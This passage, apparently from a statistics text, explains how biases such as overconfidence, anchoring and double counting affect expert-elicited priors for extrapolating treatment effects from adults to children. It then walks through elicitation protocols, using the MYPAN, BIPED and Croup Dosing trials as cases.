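The last column is a rough conversion that assumes normally distributed errors around a correct centre. For example, a 98 per cent range should extend 2.33 standard deviations either side of the centre, whereas a range that contains the truth 70 per cent of the time extends only 1.04. Some misses will have come from a wrong centre rather than a narrow range, but widening the range is the only protection when nobody knows which way the centre is wrong.

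An overconfident expert downweights the evidence too little. If the expert in the worked example were as overconfident as the judges of general-knowledge quantities, the between-population standard deviation should have been about 0.34, not 0.15. The estimate for children would then be −0.28 (0.23) instead of −0.35 (0.15), and its 95 per cent interval would run from −0.73 to +0.16, so it would no longer exclude zero effect.

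The oncologists probably did well because they regularly learn how long their patients live. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors in palliative care were also accurate on average. They gave patients a mean probability of 58.2 per cent of surviving 30 days, and 60.3 per cent survived. But doctors seldom learn how a drug's average effect in children compares with its effect in adults, so their being well calibrated about patients' survival is only weak evidence that they are well calibrated about the shift.

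### Anchoring on the source result

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in view and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

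In extrapolation, the number experts have in front of them is usually the adult result. An expert who adjusts too little will put the effect in children too close to it, which makes the shift too small. The wheel experiment can't show how large this error would be, because the adult result, unlike a number from a wheel, is relevant evidence and gives an expert good reason to stay fairly near it.

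A rough calculation suggests that anchoring on the adult result does most damage when the populations really differ. In the wheel experiment, answers moved by 20 points when the starting number moved by 55, or about 36 per cent of the distance. If the adult result had the same pull, an expert who would otherwise have given a shift of +0.10 would give +0.06. The estimate for children in the worked example would then move from −0.35 to −0.37, which hardly matters. An expert who would otherwise have given +0.40 would give about +0.25, and the final estimate would move by 0.11.

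A number can influence experts even when they know it is unreliable. Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, describe a clinician who starts from the result of a poor study and, knowing its flaws, adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. They also warn that an expert's answer to one question can become the anchor for the next. In a network meta-analysis, where an expert may have to give a shift for each of several treatments, this could make the stated shifts more alike than the expert believes they are.

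Analysts often send experts a dossier of earlier studies, but some researchers fear that experts then treat the exercise as a test and try to match the published results. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) found this concern in some of the 41 publications on eliciting priors for clinical trials that they reviewed in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*. They still favour a dossier, because without one experts consider only the evidence they already know.

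### Memorable patients and misleading resemblance

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which people estimated how many committees one could form from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, and the numbers are equal because each choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. Small committees are easier to imagine, so people thought there were more of them.

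A paediatrician asked about a treatment may think first of a child who recovered unexpectedly or one who had a severe relapse. Such memories bias the shift towards the remembered outcome. Availability can also make the standard deviation too small. An expert may readily think of differences in dose between adults and children but overlook that the childhood form of the disease has different causes, and so allow too little for a difference in effect. The risk is probably greatest in rare diseases, where even specialists may have seen few patients, as Morgan and colleagues point out.

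Representativeness is a different shortcut, in which people judge probability by resemblance. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, subjects read short descriptions of people from a group of engineers and lawyers. One description gave no clue to the man's profession. Subjects put the probability that he was an engineer at 50 per cent, whether they had been told that engineers made up 70 per cent of the group or 30 per cent. When they had no description, they used these percentages correctly.

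An expert who relies on resemblance will notice that a disease looks the same in adults and children and expect the treatment to work equally well in both. The expert may then set both the shift and the standard deviation too small, having neglected the base rate, which is how often treatments for similar diseases have worked differently in children. A striking difference between the age groups could instead lead the expert to set too large a shift.

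Judging by resemblance also leads people to ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year on which over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the small hospital, with about 55 such days against about 25 at the large one, because percentages vary more in small samples. Only 21 students chose it, while 53 said the numbers would be about the same.

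The students may have known little statistics, but Tversky and Kahneman describe similar errors among experienced research psychologists, who placed too much faith in small samples. An expert who made the same error would treat a handful of children from their own clinic as strong evidence about the shift, and so give it too small a standard deviation.

### Hoping for an effect

Motivational biases come from wanting a particular answer. An investigator who hopes that a drug works in children may remember favourable evidence more easily and examine it less critically. When negative values favour the treatment, this makes the shift too negative. If the investigator refuses to consider that the drug might do harm, the standard deviation can also be too small. Bojke and colleagues note that caution can cause the opposite bias, with experts giving too much weight to the worst outcomes.

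In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials to forecast their own trials' results, and 740 replied. Among the 104 trials with a known main result, the mean forecast probability of a statistically significant benefit was 59.6 per cent, but only 43.3 per cent of the trials found one. The investigators were even more optimistic about finishing on time, giving it an average probability of 72.2 per cent when only 13.4 per cent of trials did so.

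Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The investigators scored 0.25 for the main result, the same as someone who always says 50 per cent. Even so, in a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time. Experts may therefore be better at saying which of two treatments is more likely to work than at giving the probability itself.

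Elicited priors can be too optimistic. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial from the early 1990s of pyrimethamine, a drug meant to prevent a brain infection in people with HIV. While the trial was running, five experts who had not seen its results estimated the probability that a patient on placebo would develop the infection or die within two years. Each then drew a distribution for the same probability on the drug. All five expected a benefit, and two put their entire distribution well below their placebo estimate. In the trial, patients on the drug died 2.5 times as often as those on placebo, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 4.8.

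Brownstein and colleagues later reran the monitoring of the trial with an equal mixture of the five priors. The mixture would have triggered the warning of harm later than a flat prior would have, because the data first had to outweigh the experts' optimism. All five experts were wrong in the same direction, though one trial isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Planned effect sizes seem to provide much more evidence of optimism. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) examined 263 trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another. In 82.1 per cent of them, the planned effect was larger than the observed one. The median planned ratio was 0.72, a reduction of 28 per cent, and the median observed ratio was 0.91. However, the planned effect is not necessarily the one investigators expect.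 A larger planned effect allows a smaller and cheaper trial, and some teams plan for the smallest benefit that would matter to patients. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* found exaggerated planned effects even though the clinicians surveyed thought the hypotheses unlikely to be true.

It is also unclear how much of the optimism comes from having a stake in the result. Atanasov and colleagues found that researchers involved in the trials were about as accurate as independent experts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 73 per cent of cancer researchers' forecasts put the chance that a repeated laboratory study would again give a significant result above 50 per cent, but none of the five repeats with results succeeded. Experts aren't always so far off. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using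 structured groups*, groups correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 84 per cent of 25 studies in the social and behavioural sciences.

An expert's general optimism about a treatment may do less harm if the analyst asks for the shift between adults and children instead of the effect in children. *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* found that primary care clinicians overestimated the benefits of common treatments. If a clinician overestimates the benefit by the same amount in adults and children, the error cancels out of the shift. An expert who is optimistic about children in particular, such as the lead investigator of a children's trial, will still give a biased shift.

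### Counting the same results twice

Double counting occurs when the same results enter an analysis through both the expert's judgement and the data. Suppose the expert in the worked example had read the children's trial, which gave an effect of −0.20, and had therefore raised the shift from +0.10 to +0.25. The prior for children would be −0.25 (0.18). Combining it with the same trial gives −0.24 (0.15), with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to +0.07, compared with −0.65 to −0.04 when the expert had not seen the trial. The prior would also agree closely with the data, so a check for conflict between them would not reveal the double counting.

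Experts can't forget results they have read, so the best protection is to ask for their judgements before the results are available, as happened in the pyrimethamine trial. When the results are already public, the analyst has to find experts who have not seen them. The PINCER trial tested a way for pharmacists to reduce medication errors. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* reports that two of the 34 experts approached declined because they knew the results. In a rare childhood disease, the few people qualified to judge may well have worked on the trial.

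Analysts can also count the source data twice. If they ask an expert directly for the effect in children, the expert will draw on the adult trials, and adding those trials again in the calculation makes the prior too precise. Asking for the shift reduces this risk, because the expert estimates only the difference from adults and the adult trials supply the adult effect. Analysts can also withhold the source results from the experts. In *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, 15 experts agreed on priors for MYPAN, a trial in a very rare disease, without knowing the results of MYCYC, a related trial. Their prior for the difference between the two treatments carried as much information as 39 patients on each treatment. If they had known the MYCYC results, some of that information would have come from MYCYC, which the analysts might later add to the calculation.

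### Three kinds of spread

An expert who gives a range may be describing how much patients differ, how much trial results vary by chance, or how uncertain the true average effect is. Suppose a drug's effect is the average fall in a symptom score among patients who take it. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the average has a standard error of 12/√36 = 2 points in a trial of 36 children and 0.4 points in a trial of 900 adults. The expert's uncertainty about the difference between the true averages in adults and children has a standard deviation of 3 points.

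| What the expert's answer describes | Standard deviation | Result if the analyst uses it as the between-population standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual children | 12 | Almost no borrowing |
| Chance variation in a trial of 36 children | 2 | Somewhat too much borrowing |
| Chance variation in a trial of 900 adults | 0.4 | Almost full pooling |
| Uncertainty about how far the true averages differ | 3 | Correct |

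The question "How much might children's results differ from adults'?" could produce any of these numbers. An expert could also combine two of them. If the analyst asks what a trial in 36 children would find, a good answer includes both the uncertainty about the true average (3) and the chance variation (2), which gives √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. The analyst would then count the chance variation again when adding the trial's results.

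Experts also confuse these kinds of spread when they read results. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. Some participants saw a graph showing only how precisely a study had estimated the average, while others saw how much individual outcomes varied, or both. Those who saw only the precision of the average could greatly overestimate the treatment effect. Those who saw both kinds of spread judged it more accurately. An expert who reads only the confidence intervals of adult trials may therefore start by overestimating the benefit.

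Asking experts for a standard deviation does not solve the problem, because nobody observes one directly. Morgan and colleagues cite evidence that experts are poor at stating standard deviations and find it easier to give most likely values than the ends of a range. The prior also depends on how the analyst interprets the answers. In the PINCER analysis, statisticians converted the same answers into two sets of priors, and the "conservative" priors were much less precise than the "optimistic" ones. Jankovic (2018), in *Using Experts' Beliefs to Inform Public Policies in Health*, trained experts in the difference between uncertainty and variability before asking them about a treatment to prevent falls.

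### Which remedies work

Among ways to reduce bias in elicitation, changing how the question is asked has the most consistent support. In one experiment reviewed by Bojke and colleagues, students were less overconfident when they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a median separately than when they gave a single 80 per cent range. This is probably because each question makes people think about a different part of the range. Bojke and colleagues recommend asking for the bounds before the median, so that the median does not become an anchor. The evidence for that order is less clear, since some studies suggest that people's own medians bias their answers less than numbers supplied by others.

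A further experiment, with epidemiologists and ecologists, added a fourth question, which asked how likely the true value was to fall within the expert's range. The experts could then revise their bounds, and their ranges became wider. The analyst can also use the answer to convert the range into a standard deviation. Suppose an expert says that the shift lies between −0.05 and +0.25. If the analyst assumes that this is a 95 per cent range, the standard deviation is 0.08. If the expert is only 70 per cent confident, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the source evidence should count for less.

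Asking people for reasons against their own view has had mixed results. Early studies found no benefit from telling groups of students to consider why they might be wrong, or from appointing one of them to argue the opposite case. A more specific exercise reduced overconfidence among environmental science students. They estimated sea level rise, thought of reasons why their highest and lowest values might be wrong, and considered whether they would bet on their ranges. The review by Bojke and colleagues gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and most of the participants were students.

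Feedback improves judgement when people receive it often. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, tend to be well calibrated about the weather, but this does not make them better at other judgements. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 148 cancer specialists to receive feedback on five practice forecasts or no feedback. The specialists then made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. The Brier score was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without, a difference well within chance. Both groups were already well calibrated, so there was little for the feedback to correct. Because the specialists estimated the probability of success rather than a range, the result does not show whether feedback would widen ranges that are too narrow.

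Simply warning experts that people give ranges that are too narrow has little effect. Training that explains the biases and teaches how to avoid them can do more. In a study of petroleum engineering students, such training reduced overconfidence but not anchoring, though an interactive course for members of the public did reduce anchoring. Practising experts can remain overconfident after training. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, experts in three African countries attended training sessions, but all of them failed a statistical test of calibration. Training is still common. Morgan and colleagues found it in 22 of the 41 publications they reviewed, including 12 of the 14 on rare diseases.

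The usual remedy for motivational bias is to choose experts without a strong interest in the result. The protocol in *Assessment of transcultural psychotherapy to treat resistant major depressive disorder*, a planned trial in children and adolescents from migrant families, used 15 clinicians who did not specialise in the therapy. It also added a pessimistic prior with half the average benefit they expected. Halving is arbitrary, but it lets readers see how far the conclusion depends on the clinicians' optimism. Excluding everyone with an interest may exclude the people who know the most about the treatment. Bojke and colleagues would exclude only those with pronounced conflicts of interest and make sure that the rest hold a range of views.

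## Preparing and running a structured elicitation

An analyst has to plan most of these safeguards before any expert answers a question. In a structured elicitation, a written protocol sets out the questions, the choice of experts, their training and how their answers become a prior. Three trials in children show how much the format can vary.

MYPAN compared mycophenolate with cyclophosphamide for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries that affects about one child in a million. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes the two-day meeting that produced the trial's priors. BIPED tests epinephrine combined with the steroid dexamethasone in infants with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (Lan, Plint and colleagues,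 2022) used video workshops instead of a meeting. The Croup Dosing Trial compares a low and a standard dose of dexamethasone for croup, a common childhood illness with a barking cough. *Remote, bivariate expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (Jiang, Aregbesola and colleagues, 2026) used much the same format as BIPED.

| | MYPAN | BIPED | Croup Dosing Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
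| Experts | 15 of 25 who showed interest | 15 of 25 invited | 12 of 33 invited |
| Format | One meeting in person | Three video workshops | Three video workshops |
| Time for each expert | Two days | 90 minutes, plus about 90 minutes' reading | 90 minutes, plus reading |
| Outcome | Remission within six months | Hospital admission within seven days | Return to the emergency department within seven days |
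| Final step | Consensus | Equal-weight average | Equal-weight average |
| Prior | Most likely remission rates of 70% on cyclophosphamide and 65% on mycophenolate | Slightly fewer admissions with treatment | Medians of 6.4% on the standard dose and 8.2% on the low dose |

Preparation is much the same whichever quantity the analyst needs, although only the MYPAN experts also judged how far a mostly adult trial applied to children.

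### Defining the quantity

The analyst starts from the number the model requires and looks for a question that experts can answer from experience. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, recommend asking about things a clinician could observe, such as the proportion of patients who recover, rather than asking directly about odds ratios or variances. They acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports this advice. The main justification is that clinicians see patients recover or relapse but would have to calculate an odds ratio.

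A precise question states the patients, treatment, dose, outcome and period. Jiang and colleagues described a one-year-old boy with mild to moderate croup and asked how many of 100 similar patients would return to the emergency department within seven days on each dose. The discussion still showed that experts had understood the question differently. Some worked in places where parents could easily take a child to a family doctor instead of back to hospital, and a visit to the family doctor would not count as a return visit. Piloting the question with a few clinicians can uncover such problems earlier, and Lan and colleagues ran three pilots.

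Asking for a number "out of 100 patients" can lead experts to include chance variation in their answers. If the true rate is 8 per cent, the number of returns in a sample of 100 children has a standard deviation of 2.7. In experiments at York, Bojke and colleagues instead asked what proportion would recover if the participant could treat everyone in the population.

An expert can express the shift by estimating how many treated children would have a bad outcome. Suppose that 40 in 100 untreated children have one. If the treatment worked as well as it does in adults in the worked example, with a log odds ratio of −0.50, about 29 in 100 treated children would have one. An expert who expects 31 implies a log odds ratio of −0.39, and so a shift of about +0.1. Changing the answer by one child changes the shift by about 0.05, a third of the expert's standard deviation, so it would be better to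 ask about 1,000 children or allow decimals.

An expert's answers to separate questions about two treatments, or two populations, are usually related. An expert who expects many return visits on one dose of dexamethasone will expect many on the other. Lan and colleagues treated the two answers as independent and acknowledged that this might be wrong. Jiang and colleagues modelled the relationship and found a correlation of 0.40. The standard deviation of the difference between the doses was 7.4 percentage points, whereas assuming independence would have given 9.6. Similarly, an analyst who asks separately about adults and children and treats the answers as independent will probably overstate the uncertainty about the shift, and so borrow too little.

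Hampson and colleagues avoided the problem of dependence by asking about the remission rate on cyclophosphamide and then about the relative merits of the two drugs. Soares, Sharples and colleagues reviewed 21 elicitations in *Experiences of structured elicitation for model based cost-effectiveness analyses*. Seven of the reports raised the issue of dependence, but three of those did nothing about it.

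### Writing the evidence dossier

Lan and colleagues sent their experts a dossier of five papers a week before the workshop, four about bronchiolitis and one describing an earlier elicitation. Jiang and colleagues sent one trial and one meta-analysis. Busy clinicians may not have read such material before they meet. Morgan and colleagues suggest going through it again at the start of the meeting, when experts can also ask questions and point out missing studies.

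The dossier makes the resulting prior harder to validate, because experts may reproduce the results they were sent. Jiang and colleagues cite the similarity between their prior and earlier evidence as a sign of reliability. Their medians were 6.4 and 8.2 per cent, close to the return rates of 5.9 and 8.8 per cent in an earlier trial, but they had sent that trial to the experts. To avoid double counting, the analyst can tell experts which studies the model already includes and ask only for what they know beyond those studies.

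### Choosing experts and recording their interests

Bojke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of expertise. Substantive expertise is knowledge of the disease and its treatment. Normative expertise is the ability to express beliefs as probabilities. Adaptive expertise is the ability to apply knowledge to an unfamiliar situation, such as a new drug or a different kind of patient. They recommend choosing people for substantive expertise and teaching them about probability, because few clinicians have both substantive and normative expertise. Extrapolation also requires adaptive expertise, but they found no clear way to measure it.

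One of the York experiments tested a simple form of adaptation. In it, 72 students with a health background or in clinical training treated simulated patients from two subgroups. The treatment worked in 35 per cent of the larger subgroup and 65 per cent of the smaller one. The students estimated the success rate in a population with the mix they had seen, and then in one split equally between the subgroups. They were no less accurate for the second population.

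The finding is encouraging but limited, because the students had seen patients from both subgroups and the correct adjustment was only 3 to 9 percentage points. A specialist in adult medicine who has never treated a child with the disease has to judge something outside their experience. For MYPAN, Hampson and colleagues looked for paediatric consultants who had seen at least one case every two years on average, a modest requirement that reflects how rare the disease is.

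The York guidance calls for at least five experts, and many other guidelines suggest five to ten. A larger group is more likely to cover the range of informed opinion, but it is harder to manage and leaves less time for each person. Morgan and colleagues cite work suggesting that the benefit of adding experts declines beyond 12. The elicitations that Soares and colleagues reviewed used between two and 23 experts.

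A panel needs experts with varied backgrounds as well as enough of them. Experts who recommend one another may have trained together and share the same views, so Bojke and colleagues prefer to find people through their publications or by listing the backgrounds the group should cover. The group can still end up less varied than planned. The Croup Dosing Trial will run in Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, but none of the nine clinicians whom Jiang and colleagues invited from Australia and New Zealand took part. All 12 participants had prescribed the standard dose in the past year, but only two had prescribed the low dose.

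Before the elicitation, experts should declare any financial or personal interest in the result. Bojke and colleagues advise recording experts' conflicts and including people who did not help to design the exercise. The rules differed between the three trials. Lan and colleagues excluded anyone with extensive involvement in BIPED, such as the lead investigator at a participating hospital. Jiang and colleagues also excluded anyone who had written a study favouring either dose. The MYPAN experts volunteered and co-authored the paper, and Hampson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who declined might have held different views.

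### Training the experts

Training lets experts practise on a question unrelated to the trial. At the MYPAN meeting, statisticians briefly showed the experts a glass jar containing 60 pink and black wooden blocks. Each expert gave the most likely proportion of pink blocks, and a value they were 75 per cent sure the true proportion exceeded. Four volunteers then each drew five blocks from a bag and put them back, while a screen showed how the draws changed the distribution. This let the experts see how a prior works before they stated one about their own patients.

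Shorter formats leave less time for training. The two video exercises included a demonstration of the software and an introduction to Bayesian statistics. Jiang and colleagues did not cover common biases or the idea of probability as a degree of belief, which they regard as a limitation. But the short format helped both their team and Lan and colleagues recruit practising emergency doctors, some of whom could not have attended a two-day meeting. In a longer session reviewed by Soares and colleagues, experts had two hours of training and then gave distributions for 18 quantities in another two hours.

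### From answers to a distribution

After training, each expert answers privately, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's number. The analyst needs a whole distribution but can ask for only a few points on it. The table shows four ways to ask, with answers for the expert in the worked example, whose shift was +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15. For simplicity, the answers are on the log odds ratio scale, but the analyst would convert them into patients per 1,000 for the meeting.

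| Method | What the expert gives | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | The median, and the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters | 0.10, with 0.00 and 0.20 |
| Tertiles | The median, and two values that make three equally likely parts | 0.10, with 0.04 and 0.16 |
| Range with a stated probability | A range that the expert is 95% sure contains the shift | −0.19 to +0.39 |
| Chips in bins | 20 chips, each worth 5%, spread over intervals 0.10 wide | 2, 3, 5, 5, 3 and 2 chips, from −0.20 to +0.40 |

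A facilitator can explain quartiles as a series of even bets. The shift is as likely to be above the median as below it, and if it is below, it is as likely to be under the lower quartile as over it. Tertiles divide the possible values into three equally likely parts instead of four. Neither method requires experts to judge extreme values, which they find hard, so the tails of the prior depend on the curve the analyst fits.

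A range is quicker to give, but its meaning depends on the stated probability. Lan et al. and Jiang et al. asked for the lowest and highest "plausible" values, then the most plausible value. They treated the lowest and highest as the ends of a 95 per cent range.

In the chips-in-bins method, also called the roulette or histogram method, experts place chips in bins to show how probable they think each range of values is. Morgan and colleagues note that the result can depend on the range and the number of bins the facilitator chooses. The number of chips also matters, because with 20 chips an expert cannot give a bin any probability between zero and 5 per cent.

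Another York experiment compared quartiles with chips. The same 72 students chose between two pills for simulated patients, saw how many recovered, and gave a distribution for the success rate of the better pill. Because the students had no other information, the researchers could calculate the correct distribution and compare it with each of the 288 answers. Neither method biased the estimates upwards or downwards. The students preferred chips by 47 to 23, and 43 per cent found chips easy, compared with 24 per cent for quartiles.

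The students' uncertainty did not change enough with the amount of evidence. After 25 days of consistent results, their distributions were usually too wide, more so with quartiles. After only ten days, with success rates that varied from day to day, their distributions were too narrow under both methods. An expert who has treated three children and one who has treated 300 may therefore give ranges that are too similar, which is a reason to ask each how much experience their answer is based on.

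Practising clinicians don't always share the students' preference. Soares and colleagues report a pilot in which two of the three experts preferred giving 95 per cent ranges over placing chips. Bojke and colleagues accept either approach, but recommend that an organisation use the same one each time so that its results are comparable.

### Fitting and checking the curve

To fit a curve, the analyst chooses a family of distributions and finds the member that comes closest to the expert's answers. A normal distribution often suits a shift, which can be positive or negative. A beta distribution suits a proportion because its values lie between 0 and 1. Each has two parameters, so two answers are enough to determine the curve. With more answers, the analyst usually minimises the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the expert stated and those the curve gives.

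A third answer lets the analyst check whether the distribution family is suitable. Suppose an expert gives a median shift of 0.10 with quartiles at 0.00 and 0.30, because a much smaller benefit in children seems more likely than a much larger one. The closest normal curve is centred at about 0.13 and puts only 45 per cent of the probability below 0.10, where the expert put 50. The analyst should then try a skewed distribution. Morgan and colleagues report that some experts think a symmetric answer is required because their statistical training mostly used normal distributions. They also found that trial teams often kept a poorly fitting distribution for mathematical convenience.

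Experts need to see what the fitted curve implies. In the worked example, it implies a one-in-four chance that children benefit more than adults. An expert who finds that too high can change the quartiles and check the new curve. The software for BIPED and the Croup Dosing Trial drew each curve as soon as the expert entered the numbers.

Effective sample size is another useful check. Hampson and colleagues told the MYPAN experts how many patients a trial would need to produce the certainty they had expressed. After seeing this number for the difference between the drugs, the group lowered its stated certainty. Even so, its prior for the difference was worth 39 patients on each drug, compared with five for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide. The experts knew more about how the drugs compared than about how well either worked. Hampson and colleagues also showed the experts how hypothetical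 trial results would change the prior, so an expert whose prior barely moved after a surprising result could see that it was too strong.

### What happens after the private answers

The main protocols all begin with private judgements and differ in how experts learn about one another's views. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates and software, ends in a facilitated discussion where the experts agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them. In the Delphi method, experts complete several rounds of questionnaires and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers after each round. IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In the York reference protocol for health-care decisions, experts give their judgements individually, preferably face to face, and may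 discuss them afterwards.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Facilitated discussion | Group consensus |
| Delphi, as adapted by the European Food Safety Authority | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Equal-weight average |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average of the second-round answers |
| York | Optional discussion after individual answers | Usually an equal-weight average |

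Cooke's method is an alternative that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Analysts often combine parts of different protocols. Lan and colleagues adapted SHELF for BIPED but averaged the answers, partly because experts in three separate workshops could not reach a single consensus.

SHELF is popular in clinical trials, and more than half of the 41 publications reviewed by Morgan and colleagues used some version of it. Consensus produces one prior with a clear meaning, and discussion among the experts can correct misunderstandings that averaging their answers would retain. Hampson and colleagues chose consensus for MYPAN because they did not want to rate the experts' competence or carry several priors through to several conclusions. The experts with the most extreme answers spoke first, and the group agreed on its prior the next morning, after a night to think it over.

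The York protocol favours individual answers because a group under pressure to agree may hide differences of opinion or follow its most confident member. In one study reviewed by Soares and colleagues, a pilot group agreed on a median healing time that was longer than the time by which it expected 70 per cent of patients to have healed, which is impossible because 70 per cent of patients cannot have healed before half have.

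Bojke and colleagues also tested how people respond to a group's answers. After giving a distribution, each of the 72 students saw a made-up group summary. Only 20 per cent changed their answer when the group agreed with them, compared with 54 per cent when it disagreed and 61 per cent when it disagreed and was also more certain than they were. In a second test, students saw three individual distributions instead of a summary. They were more likely to revise when the three agreed with one another (53 per cent) than when they did not (24 per cent).

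For Delphi to improve accuracy, the less accurate members should move towards the group more than the accurate ones do. The experiments found no sign of this, which Bojke and colleagues take as a reason to doubt the benefit of repeated rounds. But the students saw only distributions, without the reasons behind them, so the result is only weak evidence about the discussions in SHELF or IDEA. Also, whenever a made-up summary differed from a student's answer, it differed in the direction of the correct answer, so the experiments cannot show how often people would follow a group that is wrong.

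In the Croup Dosing Trial, a 15-minute discussion narrowed the spread of the experts' mean estimates for the low dose. They ranged from 2.5 to 26.6 per cent before it and from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent afterwards. The experts may have learned from one another or just conformed, and Jiang and colleagues say they cannot tell which. But agreement does not always make people more certain. In BIPED, the experts were less sure about the size of the benefit after their discussion.

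The BIPED prior still had a large effect on the design of the trial. Lan and colleagues calculated that, with this prior, 410 infants in each group would give a 95 per cent interval for the difference in admission rates that was on average less than 9 percentage points wide. A flat prior would have required 610 in each group, so using the experts' judgements reduced the total sample needed by about 400 infants.

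### Recording the reasons

Bojke and colleagues advise publishing the questions, the experts' answers and their reasons. Readers can then judge whether an answer rests on evidence or habit, and may spot a misunderstanding. In one elicitation reviewed by Soares and colleagues, an expert wrote that the question was outside their area of research but gave extremely certain probabilities. Without the comment, the analyst would have taken those numbers as strong evidence.

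Experts' reasons are worth collecting in both rounds. Jiang and colleagues recommend writing them down again in the second round, because knowing why each expert changed their answer would help to separate learning from conformity. For a shift between adults and children, the reasons also help the analyst choose between an additive and a proportional model.

### How MYPAN used a mostly adult trial

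After the MYPAN experts had agreed on their priors, Hampson and colleagues turned to MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in 132 adults and eight children. Its patients had ANCA-associated vasculitis, a related disease, so the experts had to allow for a difference in disease as well as in age. They first learned how MYCYC was designed, but not its results. Each expert then answered written questions about how remission rates in the two trials were likely to be related. The answers were displayed on flip charts, the experts explained them, and the group agreed on a common view.

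The experts saw the MYCYC results only after they had agreed how relevant the trial was. Remission had occurred in 74 per cent of patients on cyclophosphamide and 73 per cent of those on mycophenolate, with 70 patients in each group. Adding the MYCYC data according to the agreed relevance raised the most likely remission rate in children from 70 to 74 per cent on cyclophosphamide and from 65 to 71 per cent on mycophenolate.

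| What the prior describes | Worth before MYCYC | Worth after MYCYC | Gain from 70 patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission rate on cyclophosphamide | 5 patients | 17 patients | 12, or 17% |
| Difference between the drugs | 39 patients per group | 48 patients per group | 9, or 13% |

The most useful feature of this design is that the MYPAN experts first judged MYCYC's relevance before seeing its results. Experts who already know that a trial agrees with them may rate it as more relevant than they otherwise would. Hampson and colleagues weakened this protection by inviting the group to revise its judgement after seeing the results. An analyst could use the first answers for the main analysis and report any later changes separately. *Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* reports that the planners of another trial, in children with a rare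 inflammatory bone disease, followed the MYPAN agenda at a meeting in London in 2016.

The MYPAN team had hoped to enrol 40 children over four years. A conventional trial would have needed 513 in each group and taken more than 30 years. Only 11 children took part, as Brogan, Arch and colleagues report in *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for remission induction in childhood polyarteritis nodosa*. Four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission.

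Combined with the prior, these results gave estimated remission rates of 71 per cent on mycophenolate and 75 per cent on cyclophosphamide, almost the same as the experts' original estimates. The 90 per cent interval for mycophenolate narrowed from 45–85 per cent to 51–83 per cent. Brogan and colleagues conclude that the two drugs have similar remission rates, but most of the support for that conclusion comes from the prior. For cyclophosphamide, the prior carried as much information as data from 17 patients, and the trial had only five patients on that drug. The trial was too small to show whether the experts were right, because four remissions in six children are compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 96 per cent.

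## Asking for the effect in the target population: antipsychotics in children and adolescents

A questionnaire takes far less time than MYPAN's two-day meeting and can reach more specialists. Evrenoglou and colleagues used one to carry evidence on antipsychotic drugs from adults with schizophrenia to children and adolescents. They showed 22 psychiatrists how much adults improve on each drug and asked how much young patients would improve. From the answers, they calculated a shift for each drug that appeared in both the adult network and the child and adolescent network.

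### The two networks

The target network has 19 randomised trials, published between 1973 and 2017, of 14 antipsychotics and placebo. The trials directly compared only 21 of the 105 possible pairs of treatments, and 19 of those comparisons each rest on a single trial. The median trial had 113 patients, and a new trial appeared every 2.3 years on average. The source network has 255 trials of 33 antipsychotics and placebo, in adults with chronic schizophrenia whose symptoms had flared up.

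The outcome is improvement in overall symptoms. Because the trials used different rating scales, Evrenoglou and colleagues compared treatments using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average improvement between two treatments divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Negative values favour the drug over placebo.

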